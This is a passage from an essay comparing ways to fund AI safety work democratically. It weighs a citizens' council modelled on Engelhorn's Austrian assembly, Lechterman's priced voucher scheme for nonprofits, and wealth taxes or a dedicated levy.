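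The council was not especially slow or expensive. It took about five months from the announcement to the result, about as long as SFF's recommenders needed after applications closed in 2026. Its members were paid €360,000 in total, or 1.4% of the money, though staff, experts and travel cost more.

Expertise would be the greater problem for AI safety. Fifty people with six weekends could not assess Resolution's mathematics, but they could decide how to divide the money among alignment research, existing harms and policy work, and leave specialists to pick the grants. The Austrian gifts averaged about €325,000. This is only one case, but it suggests that a council may prefer many modest grants to one bet of $160m.

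The council answers more of the democratic objection than anything SFF does. Saunders-Hastings objected that the people affected by giving circles have no part in them, whereas almost any resident of Austria could have been invited to join the council. But people who reply to an invitation may differ from people who ignore it, and the public couldn't remove the council's members. Engelhorn also decided that there would be a council, how much money it would have and what it could not fund. Saunders-Hastings quotes Lechterman's requirement that "major social outcomes must issue from collectively authorized decisions", and Austrian voters did not authorise Engelhorn's decisions. The council does fit Lechterman's advice to donors who act in place of a government. A similar council for AI risk would have to invite people from many countries.

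### Vouchers in place of cash

Lechterman's own reform would not depend on a donor's goodwill. As Saunders-Hastings describes it, every citizen would get vouchers of equal value to give to nonprofits. Rich people could buy more, but the price would rise with the number they bought. For work meant to shape public debate, nonprofits could accept only vouchers, so nobody could get around the scheme with cash.

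Suppose each voucher is worth $100 to a nonprofit, and a donor pays $100 for the first extra voucher and $100 more for each one after that than for the one before. Ten extra vouchers, worth $1,000 to the recipient, would cost $5,500. A thousand, worth $100,000, would cost about $50m. These prices are invented, but any schedule that rises steeply would make it prohibitively expensive for one couple to dominate a debate.

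Giving every American adult one voucher a year would distribute about $27bn. Groups that argue about AI policy would need vouchers from roughly ten million people to raise $1bn, the total Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety work this year. Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but they might still prefer to support a church or an animal shelter. Seattle has given residents vouchers for local election campaigns since 2017, and fewer than one in ten have used them in most elections.

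Everyone could see the result of such a scheme, and groups that lost public support could lose their funding. Groups would then depend less on a few donors and more on publicity, so a think tank with a dull but important proposal would do badly. In the United States, a ban on cash gifts for public argument would also probably violate the First Amendment.

Vouchers would largely answer the complaint that the rich have too much say in public debate. They would do much less about Resolution, since alignment research isn't mainly an attempt to persuade anyone. They would also leave out foreigners, and Lechterman doesn't propose them as a way to run essential services.

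### Taxing the wealth instead

Engelhorn would have preferred the state to tax her inheritance. Austria abolished its inheritance tax in 2008, and she set up the council partly in protest. Taxation meets the democratic objection most directly, because legislators decide in public how to spend the money, opponents can contest the decision, and voters can replace the people who made it.

A yearly tax of 2% on a $10bn fortune would raise $200m, enough to fund another Resolution with $40m left over. Alexander objects that the government would spend the money on something else. Congress could meet that objection with a levy reserved for AI safety. An annual charge of 0.1% on Anthropic's value at its stock market listing would raise $1.5bn, about 80% of the $1.85bn that all the private funders listed expect to give in 2026.

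Public agencies would then need to find good projects to fund with that money. They could hire the same experts as the foundations, at government salaries, but would struggle to move as fast as Coefficient, which made one grant in six weeks. A hostile president could also redirect the agencies, so it would be safer to tax some of the wealth and leave the rest with private donors.

The money from a levy might not go to its intended purpose either. The 1969 law taxed foundations' investment income, and Congress justified the tax as a way to pay for supervising them. The revenue has gone into the general budget ever since.
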